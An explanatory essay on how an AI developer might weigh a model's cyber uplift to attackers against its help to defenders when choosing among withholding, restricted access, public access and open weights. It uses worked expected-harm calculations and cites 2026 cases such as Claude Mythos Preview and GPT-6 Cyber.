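# How to combine AI's help to attackers and to defenders into a release decision

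## The decision, the release options and a worked example

AI models that can read and write software are useful both to people who break into computer systems and to people who protect them. A developer that has trained such a model must decide whether to release it, to whom and in what form. The developer usually has separate estimates of how much the model would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and needs a rule to combine them into one decision. Several rules exist, which rest on different assumptions and can give different answers from the same estimates.

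### Uplift is a comparison

A model that searches program code for security flaws can help both defenders and attackers. The company behind a web browser can use it to find a flaw, write a correction (a patch) and send it to users. A criminal gang can run the same search, find the same flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take over other people's machines.

Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, comes close to this plain case. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. Carlini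 and colleagues, who work there, attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. A newer case is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026. According to PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux*, OpenAI's automated pipeline built working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, and the company sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

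The two kinds of help need not grow together. Epoch AI, a research institute, warns against conflating finding flaws with developing exploits. In Anthropic's tests, its earlier model Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment.

Offensive uplift is how much more attackers can achieve with a model than without it. Defensive uplift is how much more defenders can prevent, find or repair with the model than without it. A high score on a hacking test isn't enough to establish either, because both depend on what people could do without the model. For example, a model that finds a flaw gives a criminal gang no uplift if the gang already rents another model that finds the same flaw. It also gives a browser company no uplift if the company's engineers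 would have found the flaw that week anyway.

A lot depends on what the world without the model looks like, and researchers choose different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI, then splits the uplift into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and more valuable targets. That baseline suits measuring what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime. A developer deciding on one release needs a narrower comparison, called marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds given the other models and tools already available. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026 that anyone can download, and found that it trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. A new closed model that only matches the best of a year ago therefore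 gives attackers little that they cannot already download.

The baseline also changes over time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. Suppose a release gives an actor a capability gain of *q*, and that without the release the actor would get an adequate substitute (by theft, by copying a hosted model, or from a foreign developer) at a rate of *λ* per year. After *t* years, the expected gain due to the release is only *q* × e^(−*λt*). In the paper's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers start with a larger gain than defenders (1.10 against 0.95) but also find substitutes faster (0.95 against 0.70 per year). After one year, the release accounts for about 0.43 units of attacker capability and 0.47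 units of defender capability. These values are assumptions, but they show that the passage of time alone can change which side gains more from a release. For amateur attackers with no other route to a substitute, almost the whole gain is still due to the release.

### Several options, one rule

A developer has four main options. It can withhold the model. It can grant restricted access, which lets only vetted users, usually defenders, use the model before or instead of the public. It can offer public access through an interface, where anyone may send requests but the developer runs the model and can monitor or block them. Or it can publish open weights, the model's numerical parameters, after which anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently.

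Developers have used most of these options, sometimes in combination. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to large technology and security companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and did not plan to make the model generally available. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full cyber abilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 and then released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

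The uplift to attackers and the uplift to defenders both depend on the release option, because each option gives different people access to the model. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) go further in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the technology itself is mostly neutral and that how people develop, deploy and control a system decides which side it favours. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a model helps attackers more than defenders without specifying the release option.

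To compare release options, a decision-maker needs to convert uplift into consequences. Added harm is the yearly harm, in dollars or lives, that offensive uplift causes under a given release option. Averted harm is the yearly harm that defensive uplift prevents under the same option, in the same unit. Net benefit is averted harm minus added harm. Added harm and averted harm are totals over everyone who uses the model, which is why *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often legitimate users make a request as well as how much an answer would help them. Some analyses estimate only one of the two. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets defensive uplift to zero and therefore treats its harm figure as an upper bound.

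An aggregation rule turns estimates of added and averted harm into a choice among release options. A rule may use only the net benefit, or it may weigh a dollar of added harm differently from a dollar of averted harm, which requires both estimates. Rules also differ in whether they use the probability of each possible outcome.

### Why multipliers do not subtract

Uplift estimates are often multipliers. Suppose attackers work 2 times faster with a model and defenders 3 times faster. Subtracting 2 from 3 doesn't show that defenders benefit more, because the two numbers multiply different things and neither is an amount of harm.

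The same multipliers for attackers and defenders can lead to opposite results, depending on how much of the defenders' job the model speeds up. In an invented example, attackers cause $90 billion of damage a year, and damage is proportional both to the number of attacks and to the number of days a typical flaw stays open, which is 30. The model doubles the number of attacks. If it also makes defenders three times faster at the whole job of closing a flaw, flaws stay open for 10 days, and yearly damage falls to 90 × 2 × 10/30 = $60 billion. But suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes only 6 of the 30 days, users take the other 24 to install the patch, and the model triples the speed of only the finding and fixing. Flaws then stay open for 26 days, and yearly damage rises to 90 × 2 × 26/30 = $156 billion.

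The second case resembles what happened with Mythos Preview, which sped up finding flaws much more than patching them. In Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026), several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. By Anthropic's count, it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Part of the gap arises because many of the reports were only weeks old and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

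In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey expresses the missing step as the offence-defence exchange rate, which is the harm that a unit of attacker capability creates divided by the harm that a unit of defender capability removes. The 0.43 and 0.47 above cannot be compared without this rate either. The rate may not be constant. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) presents a mathematical model of flaws and the attackers who exploit them, in which the result depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both sides, including patching, but the number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded because the discovery of flaws has become the slow step.

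### When shared knowledge favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out the conditions that decide whether publishing potentially harmful research leads to more misuse or less. They wrote after OpenAI had released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. For attackers, the conditions are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how costly it is to spread.

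In their account, publication matters most to actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The zone includes less skilled actors when the knowledge takes less skill to apply, so a model that gives finished exploits to people with no security training widens it considerably.

Software meets these conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers may well have found the flaw on their own, so secrecy does little to protect users. Biology meets the conditions badly. Some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine (Shevlane and Dafoe's example is HIV), and where no countermeasure is possible, a paper on how to make a pathogen gives defenders very little they can use, however many of them read it. Physical locks also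 meet the conditions badly. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems by hand.

Shevlane and Dafoe's case for software assumes that patches arrive in time, which is now a weaker assumption. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported, from Anthropic's research, that Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They point to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash, which raised similar fears when they were new and are now a standard defensive tool. But they concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. Whether software continues to favour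 defenders therefore depends on how quickly they adopt the new tools, whereas quick adoption would not help much against a virus that no vaccine stops.

One part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is hard to reconcile with marginal risk. They exclude the common defence that someone else would soon have published the same thing, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is reasonable, because if five developers each treat the other four's upcoming releases as part of the baseline, every release looks harmless even though their combined effect may not be. But a developer that ignores models already in circulation withholds from defenders something that attackers have. A sensible baseline includes the models that exist today. Including what competitors might release next year is much harder to justify, since they may be reasoning in the same way.

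The framework also leaves out every benefit of publication other than security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Net benefit, as defined above, leaves them out too.

### The worked example

A developer has a model that finds software flaws. The developer can offer public access through an interface, restrict access, or withhold the model. All the numbers are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. Added harm is before the slash, averted harm is after it, and net benefit is in brackets.

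| State of the world | Probability | Public access | Restricted access | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: defenders adopt the model quickly | 60% | 10 / 40 (+30) | 1 / 6 (+5) | 0 / 0 (0) |
| B: defenders adopt the model slowly | 39% | 30 / 15 (−15) | 3 / 4 (+1) | 0 / 0 (0) |
| C: a catastrophic attack | 1% | 600 / 15 (−585) | 24 / 4 (−20) | 0 / 0 (0) |

The developer does not know which state it is in. States A and B differ in how fast hospitals, utilities and small firms adopt the model, and there are good reasons to take B, the slower case, seriously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes it hard for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, while attackers face no such constraint. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes under-resourced organisations that run old systems, cannot absorb the defences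 and face attackers who have the new tools. State C has the same averted harm as state B, so it is easiest to read as slow adoption plus one enormous attack that the model makes possible. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so the 600 in that row would more than double it.

Restricted access reduces added harm more than it reduces averted harm. In states A and B, it allows a tenth of the added harm of public access and keeps 15% and 27% of the averted harm, respectively. These figures assume that vetting works fairly well and that the vetted users protect a good deal of other people's software. Similarly, in Commey's illustrative values, controlled access keeps 18% of the defensive reach of an open release and 4% of the amateur misuse. Some added harm remains under restricted access because a vetted user can misuse the model or lose control of an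 account.

Withholding scores zero in every state because it is the baseline for the other columns. That baseline still includes ordinary cybercrime and whatever attackers do with other developers' models.

The example makes two important simplifications. The probabilities are the same for every option, although a public release could well make a catastrophic attack more likely as well as larger. The table also omits open weights, because nobody can recall them after release, and yearly figures don't account for losses the developer cannot stop.

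## Estimating added and averted harm in the same unit

The worked example uses invented dollar figures. To replace them, a developer has to estimate yearly losses from test results, such as a model's success at simulated break-ins. Researchers have a fairly standard method for estimating added harm, but its inputs are weak. There is no comparable method yet for averted harm, and the published models discussed below mostly leave it out.

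### The expected-harm formula

For one type of attack, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year (*N*) times the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) times the average harm per success (*h*). The added harm is this product with the AI model minus the same product without it:

added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

An analyst sums this over all types of attack, then scales the total by an exposure multiplier, the harm a release option allows relative to public access through an interface.

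*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, applies the formula to ten types of attack. One of them is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. In this example, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview leads to 10% more attempts, and 60% of the extra ones succeed. That gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion of added harm.

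The formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the $12 billion covers only the extra attempts. It assumes that the original 50,000 attempts still succeed half the time, so established gangs gain nothing from the model. If those attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, total harm would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $132 billion, and added harm would be $32 billion. The paper gives AI-assisted attempts a higher success rate for six types of attack, and making the same change for all six raises its overall total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. The paper treats the $67.9 billion as an upper bound, but because of this omission it may well be too low.

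### Where the numbers come from

The $67.9 billion rests on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier figures and then combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals (both scaled up to the world) and global spending on cybersecurity. The total includes losses and the costs of responding to attacks and defending against them, but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI's count of reported US losses for 2024 was much lower, at $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints, because most victims never complain.

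The breakdown of the $500 billion is much less certain than the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets the figures for the ten types of attack so that they add up to the total, so they aren't independent evidence. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from AISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. A real company would also have staff watching for intruders. The paper also calculates the rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps of such an attack, which gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the figure it uses. It leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

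Whether a release option looks acceptable depends on the exposure multipliers. Each multiplier is the product of four factors, plus an allowance for leaks. The factors are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how much they can do with it, and how often they escape detection. The multipliers vary by type of attacker. Under restricted access, for example, a low-skill fraudster almost never passes vetting, while a state's intelligence service can pose as a legitimate customer.

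| Release option | Exposure multiplier | Added harm at a $500 billion baseline | Added harm at $100 billion and $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion and $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion and $78.7 billion |
| Restricted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion and $0.63 billion |
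| Developer's own use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

To keep yearly added harm under $1 billion, the damage figure that California law uses for a single catastrophic incident, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public exposure (1 / 67.9). Restricted access is well below that in the table, at about 0.5%. However, if existing attackers also become more effective, as in the corrected calculation above, restricted access adds about $0.8 billion at the central baseline and exceeds $1 billion towards the top of the range. The worked example assumes much less effective vetting, with restricted access allowing between 4% and 10% of the added harm of public access.

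The 1.5% also depends on comparing release with a world without AI, and on the paper's numbers this choice of baseline matters more than most of the modelling. The paper estimates that public access to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Mythos Preview, adds $55.9 billion in risk, and that even a model unable to complete the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion. If GPT-5.5 is already public, the marginal risk of releasing a Mythos-class model is closer to $12 billion than to $68 billion, and exposure would have to fall to about 8% rather than 1.5%.

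The researchers call all these parameters "author-calibrated priors", meaning starting guesses they chose to illustrate the method. They warn against using them in a release decision without independent validation. Their strongest claim is that public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range for the baseline, which seems right given their assumptions. The claim about restricted access is much more fragile, because nobody has measured how often vetting fails.

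The central estimate does not subtract any harm that AI helps defenders avert. As a sensitivity check, the paper removes 25%, 50% or 75% of the added harm from phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords), email fraud and other high-volume attacks. This lowers the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion, respectively. Removing all of the added harm from these attacks leaves about $18 billion.

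This check is weaker than it looks because a discount of this kind can cancel added harm but can't prevent any of the $500 billion that happens anyway. Under this formula, net benefit therefore can't be positive for any release option. Yet a 14% cut in existing cybercrime would be enough to offset the entire $67.9 billion. Whether defenders could achieve that cut with the AI model is perhaps the most important question for the release, and the formula has no term for it.

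### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No dataset links a model's score on a hacking test to the number of companies that criminals will break into. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published two papers that use expert judgement to estimate this link. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

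The researchers first estimate harm without AI from crime statistics and case studies. Then they rank the tasks in a standard test of hacking ability from easy to hard and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to assume that a model can do every task up to that difficulty and to estimate some quantity for attackers who have the model, such as their chance of getting into a small firm's network. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values to produce a distribution of yearly harm.

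The method depends on people who know both AI and cybersecurity, and few of them have the time. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Those nine covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, because each scenario required 50 estimates per expert per round. The baseline for that scenario without AI is 10 criminal groups × 200 attacks a year × a 6.4% chance of success × about $0.8 million per success, or $102 million a year. Most of the $0.8 million is recovery cost. The ransom adds only about $165,000, because roughly 70% of victims don't pay.

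For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attacks or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies the estimates together, so these gaps compounded, and the total uplift calculated from the human estimates was in places more than ten times the simulated one. If the humans are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

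The uncertainty is wide even within one group. With the best AI systems of October 2025, the simulated experts' range for yearly harm in the ransomware scenario was $9 million to $1.7 billion (the 5th and 95th percentiles), a factor of about 200. In the models, AI raised harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Harm fell in the other two, espionage by top-tier state hackers and ransomware against large firms, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one. The researchers think this is partly an artefact, since the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out its most costly outcomes.

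There is some evidence that experts catch errors. Murray and colleagues describe a test in which the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and their reviewer objected to all three. But this was one person checking figures about ordinary cybercrime, which he had experience with. Nobody has comparable experience of how much a future model will help a ransomware gang. In the main study, one expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

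The two approaches also disagree about how often attacks succeed without AI. For ransomware against smaller firms, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that 20% of attempts succeed, about three times the 6.4% in the SaferAI model, even though SaferAI's attackers are somewhat more skilled. Neither approach gives a developer the number it needs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* covers all cybercrime but relies on guesses. The SaferAI models are detailed but cover only narrow scenarios, and the researchers acknowledge that far more of them would be needed to estimate total risk. The models also leave out any response by defenders, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

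### From flaws found to harm averted

The defensive side needs its own chain, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview. That is a large number for mature, heavily tested software, but it measures only the first step in the chain.

A simple formula covers the rest:

averted harm = *F* × *h* × [*p*₀ − *p*₁ × (1 − *i*)]

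Here *F* is the number of flaws fixed, and *h* is the harm if criminals exploit a flaw while every copy of the software is vulnerable. *p*₀ is the chance that they would find and exploit the flaw without the fix. *p*₁ is the chance that they exploit it once the patch is public, and *i* is the share of users who install the patch in time. *p*₁ is normally higher than *p*₀, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what changed.

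Firefox is close to the best case because Mozilla writes the patches itself and the browser updates automatically. Suppose, then, that Mozilla fixes all 271 flaws and 90% of users install the patches in time. The remaining values are invented, with *h* at $20 million, *p*₀ at 2% and *p*₁ at 6%. Each fix then averts $20 million × (0.02 − 0.06 × 0.1) = $280,000, and all 271 avert about $76 million.

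The result changes a lot if any link is weaker. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws in Anthropic's May count. At that rate, a set of 271 flaws yields only 38 fixes and about $11 million. If only half of users install a patch, each fix causes a net loss of $200,000, because it reveals to attackers a flaw that half the machines still have. With these values, a patch reduces harm only if at least two-thirds of users install it. A count of published patches can therefore overstate the benefit considerably, though this doesn't mean that vendors should keep quiet about flaws, because attackers may find them anyway.

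The most important number, *p*₀, is also the hardest to know. If *p*₁ changes in proportion to *p*₀, the Firefox fixes avert about $8 million if the true value of *p*₀ is 0.2% instead of 2%, and about $760 million if it is 20%. Even with an exact count of the flaws Mozilla fixed, an estimate of averted harm could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

*p*₀ also depends on the release decision itself. Suppose that public access lets attackers find the same flaws and raises *p*₀ from 2% to 10%. A fix that reaches every user before any attacker strikes now averts $2 million instead of $400,000. But the release would have caused $1.6 million of that harm, so that amount should count as averted harm only if it also appears in added harm. If separate teams estimate the two sides, they could easily count it only as averted harm.

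### Why averted harm is harder to measure

Successful attacks leave evidence such as locked computers, missing money and police complaints, though the record is poor because attackers publish little and companies often hide breaches. People who use a patched browser can't tell whether the patch protected them, because an attack that never happened leaves no evidence. Analysts can count flaws, patches and installations, but they have to infer how much harm the installations averted by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the patches, which nobody can observe.

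A drop in attacks on one product can overstate the averted harm, because criminals who can't get in through Firefox may send phishing emails instead. Defenders would also have averted some of the harm without the model. Mozilla already searched its code for flaws before Mythos Preview, and that work would have found some of the 271 flaws.

The $500 billion baseline includes spending on cybersecurity, so the cost of defence can be counted as harm. If AI leads companies to spend $20 billion more on fixing flaws and criminals steal $20 billion less as a result, a measure of this kind shows no improvement.

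When a developer restricts access to a model, some organisations get it months before others that run similar systems. Comparing the two groups' losses over those months would give a rough estimate of averted harm. Early recipients tend to be large, well-run companies that were already safer than average, so the comparison would have to adjust for that.

### Putting a price on lives

Cyberattacks can kill people, for example by shutting down a hospital, but the SaferAI models include only economic damage, for simplicity. To add deaths to a dollar total, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Government agencies such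 as the US Department of Transportation use such a figure to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost.

In cybersecurity, converting deaths to dollars usually changes the total only a little. At $10 million per life, an attack that costs hospitals $200 million and leads to five deaths comes to $250 million. In biology, the conversion determines nearly all of the total. A pandemic that kills a million people comes to $10 trillion, 20 times the yearly cost of cybercrime, and a value of $5 million per life would halve that. The method is also harder to justify here, since what people pay to avoid tiny risks to themselves may be a poor guide to how much a society should pay to avoid mass death.

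*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* measures biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid a contestable conversion into money. It gives no estimate, because large biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no baseline for an AI model to raise. Counting lives separately from money works when the harms added and averted are both mostly lost lives. But if a model might help prevent billions of dollars of fraud while slightly raising the chance of a deadly outbreak, someone has to choose an exchange rate between lives and money or adopt a rule that doesn't need one.

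### Errors on the two sides are linked

Estimates of added and averted harm share many inputs, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, added and averted harm both fall to a fifth of their estimates. Net benefit also falls to a fifth but keeps its sign. Comparing an estimate with a fixed limit such as $1 billion is more sensitive to this error, because the limit doesn't shrink with the estimates. The same applies to an error in the harm per incident, and partly to an error in the model's ability to find flaws, because that ability helps both attackers and defenders.

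Other errors push added and averted harm in opposite directions. If an analyst overestimates how fast hospitals and utilities install patches, added harm will be higher than expected and averted harm lower. Under public access in the worked example, slow adoption (state B) triples added harm and cuts averted harm by more than half.

The uncertainty in the net benefit depends on how the errors in the two harm estimates are correlated. Suppose averted harm is estimated at $40 billion with a typical error (standard deviation) of $20 billion, and added harm at $30 billion with a typical error of $15 billion. The estimated net benefit is $10 billion. If the errors are uncorrelated, its typical error is √(20² + 15²) = $25 billion. If their correlation is +0.8, it falls to about $12 billion, and if the correlation is −0.8, it rises to about $33 billion. A developer that estimates each side carefully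 but separately doesn't know which of these cases applies.

The SaferAI researchers already handle a version of this problem for attackers. Each time they draw random values, they take all of them from one expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about the number of attacks is also pessimistic about the damage in that draw. Researchers could extend this method to defenders by asking the same experts about both sides and drawing each expert's answers together. BountyBench, one of the tests behind the SaferAI estimates, already provides material for the defensive questions because it includes tasks in which a model has to patch real flaws as well as exploit them.

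### What realised losses can reveal

Actual losses should eventually show whether these estimates are any good, but yearly totals are a crude test. An increase of $67.9 billion would be about 14% of a baseline that nobody knows to within a factor of two. Ordinary fluctuations are also much bigger than that. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, while AI models were getting better at hacking. A developer that released a model in the spring of 2026 couldn't tell from the year's total whether it had added $70 billion of harm, averted $70 billion or done neither.

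Very large effects would show up in yearly loss figures. Murray and colleagues point out that a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage is easy to check against those figures, and they count this as an advantage of giving numbers. So a year without an obvious surge in losses is decent evidence against the most extreme forecasts, but very weak evidence about a net effect of a few tens of billions in either direction.

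Counts of vulnerabilities arrive faster, but they are easy to misread. One automated system, TitanCA, has found 203 confirmed and previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and that work has led to 118 entries in the public CVE catalogue of flaws. Such counts go up when defenders search harder, so a record number of disclosures is compatible with falling harm, or with rising harm if patches arrive late. At most, the count gives *F*, and only after someone checks how many of the flaws have fixes.

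Incident reports could supply more data, but in December 2025 Murray and colleagues judged that reports of incidents involving AI were too scarce to support robust statistics. New laws in California and the EU require some reporting, which may help. The most useful records would show when a vendor published each patch, when attackers first exploited the flaw, and what share of machines still lacked the patch on that day. Measurements from these records would replace the invented values of *p*₁ and *i* in the formula above, leaving *p*₀, the chance that attackers would have used a flaw nobody had fixed, as the main guess.

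## Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit

A natural way to combine the two estimates is to subtract one from the other and choose the release option with the best result. Economists compare the costs and benefits of dams and vaccines in this way. Under uncertainty, the rule uses expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability:

value of a release option = expected averted harm − *w* × expected added harm

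The harm weight, *w*, is how many dollars of averted harm are needed to offset one dollar of added harm. At *w* = 1, the rule picks the option with the highest expected net benefit. A developer might choose a higher weight because it thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The harm weight is a value judgement, unlike Commey's offence-defence exchange rate, which evidence could in principle settle.

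### Small changes reverse the verdict

In the worked example, public access averts 0.60 × 40 + 0.39 × 15 + 0.01 × 15 = $30.0 billion of expected harm a year and adds 0.60 × 10 + 0.39 × 30 + 0.01 × 600 = $23.7 billion. About a quarter of the added harm comes from the catastrophic attack in state C, even though state C has a probability of only 1%. Restricted access averts $5.2 billion and adds $2.01 billion. The table shows the value of each option at four harm weights, in billions of dollars a year.

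| Harm weight | Public access | Restricted access | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 3.19 | 0 | Public access |
| 1.2 | 1.56 | 2.79 | 0 | Restricted access |
| 2 | −17.40 | 1.18 | 0 | Restricted access |
| 3 | −41.10 | −0.83 | 0 | Withholding |

Public access averts $24.8 billion more harm than restricted access but also adds $21.69 billion more, so restricted access becomes the better option when added harm is weighted more than 24.8 / 21.69, or about 1.14, times as heavily as averted harm. Restricted access averts $5.2 billion more harm than withholding and adds $2.01 billion more, so withholding becomes the best option at weights above 5.2 / 2.01, or about 2.59.

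An error in the estimates has the same effect as a change in the weight. If the developer has underestimated added harm by 15% for every option, public access is no longer the best choice even at *w* = 1. Errors of that size are easy to make. For example, correcting the omission in the $67.9 billion estimate raised it by a factor of about 2.4.

The decision is just as sensitive to the probabilities. If the chance of quick adoption stays at 60% and probability moves from state B to state C, restricted access becomes better than public access once state C reaches about 1.6%, and public access becomes worse than withholding at about 2.1%. Nobody can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented attack from a 1.6% chance. If state C instead stays at 1%, restricted access becomes the best option when the chance of quick adoption drops below about 52%.

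Commey's version of the subtraction also counts benefits other than security and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. He compared four policies at 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy at 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by public release at 31.3%, permanently controlled access at 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions at 6.8%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Permanently controlled access was best at 7.7% of the combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and at 32.3% when he widened them.

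### Reading a decision backwards

The same arithmetic can run in the other direction, from a decision to the beliefs and values that would justify it. In the worked example, public access beats restricted access only if

*w* × (16.2 + 549*p*) < 24.8

where *p* is the probability of state C, again at the expense of state B. The bracket is the extra harm that public access adds, and 24.8 is the extra harm it averts. A developer that chooses restricted access must therefore put the left side at 24.8 or more. With *w* = 1, that means a catastrophe probability of at least 1.6%. With *p* = 0, it means a harm weight of at least 1.53. Outsiders who see only the decision can't tell whether the developer is pessimistic about attacks or especially averse to causing harm.

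Withholding implies much stronger views. At *w* = 1, it is the best option only if the probability of state C exceeds 16%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the added harm at $67.9 billion under public access and $0.32 billion under restricted access. Anthropic chose restricted access for Mythos Preview. If it had used these figures with a harm weight of 1, its choice would imply that it expected public access to avert at most $67.6 billion a year more than restricted access, or about 13.5% of the estimated cost of cybercrime. With a weight of 2, the limit would be about $135 billion. There is no sign that Anthropic did this calculation, and a company also has to consider its reputation and legal liability. It may have wanted to begin with the option it could most easily change later. The calculation is still useful because it gives critics a number to dispute. Someone who thinks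 that public access would cut cybercrime by 20% should object to the decision at a weight of 1 and accept it at a weight of 2.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $600 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $6 billion. Risk neutrality makes sense for someone who takes many small, independent gambles, because the losses and gains average out. A release that could cause $600 billion of damage isn't a small gamble, and successive releases aren't independent if the same weakness in hospitals or power grids makes all of them dangerous. Rules such as CVaR and maximin don't assume risk neutrality.

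Subtraction also needs a common unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers have to weigh whether defensive AI brings a "net security benefit". Calculating that benefit requires valuing deaths, stolen state secrets and days without electricity in the same unit.

The rule, which economists call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, ignores who gains and who loses. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Under public access in state A, large companies could collect most of the $40 billion of averted harm while the $10 billion of added harm falls on clinics, schools and small firms. This is a realistic worry, since in 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and those that fall behind, according to ITPro's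 *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. Even mild concern for the losers can change the decision. If half of the added harm falls on people whose losses count 1.3 times as much, and the averted harm goes to others, the average harm weight is 1.15, which is enough to favour restricted access.

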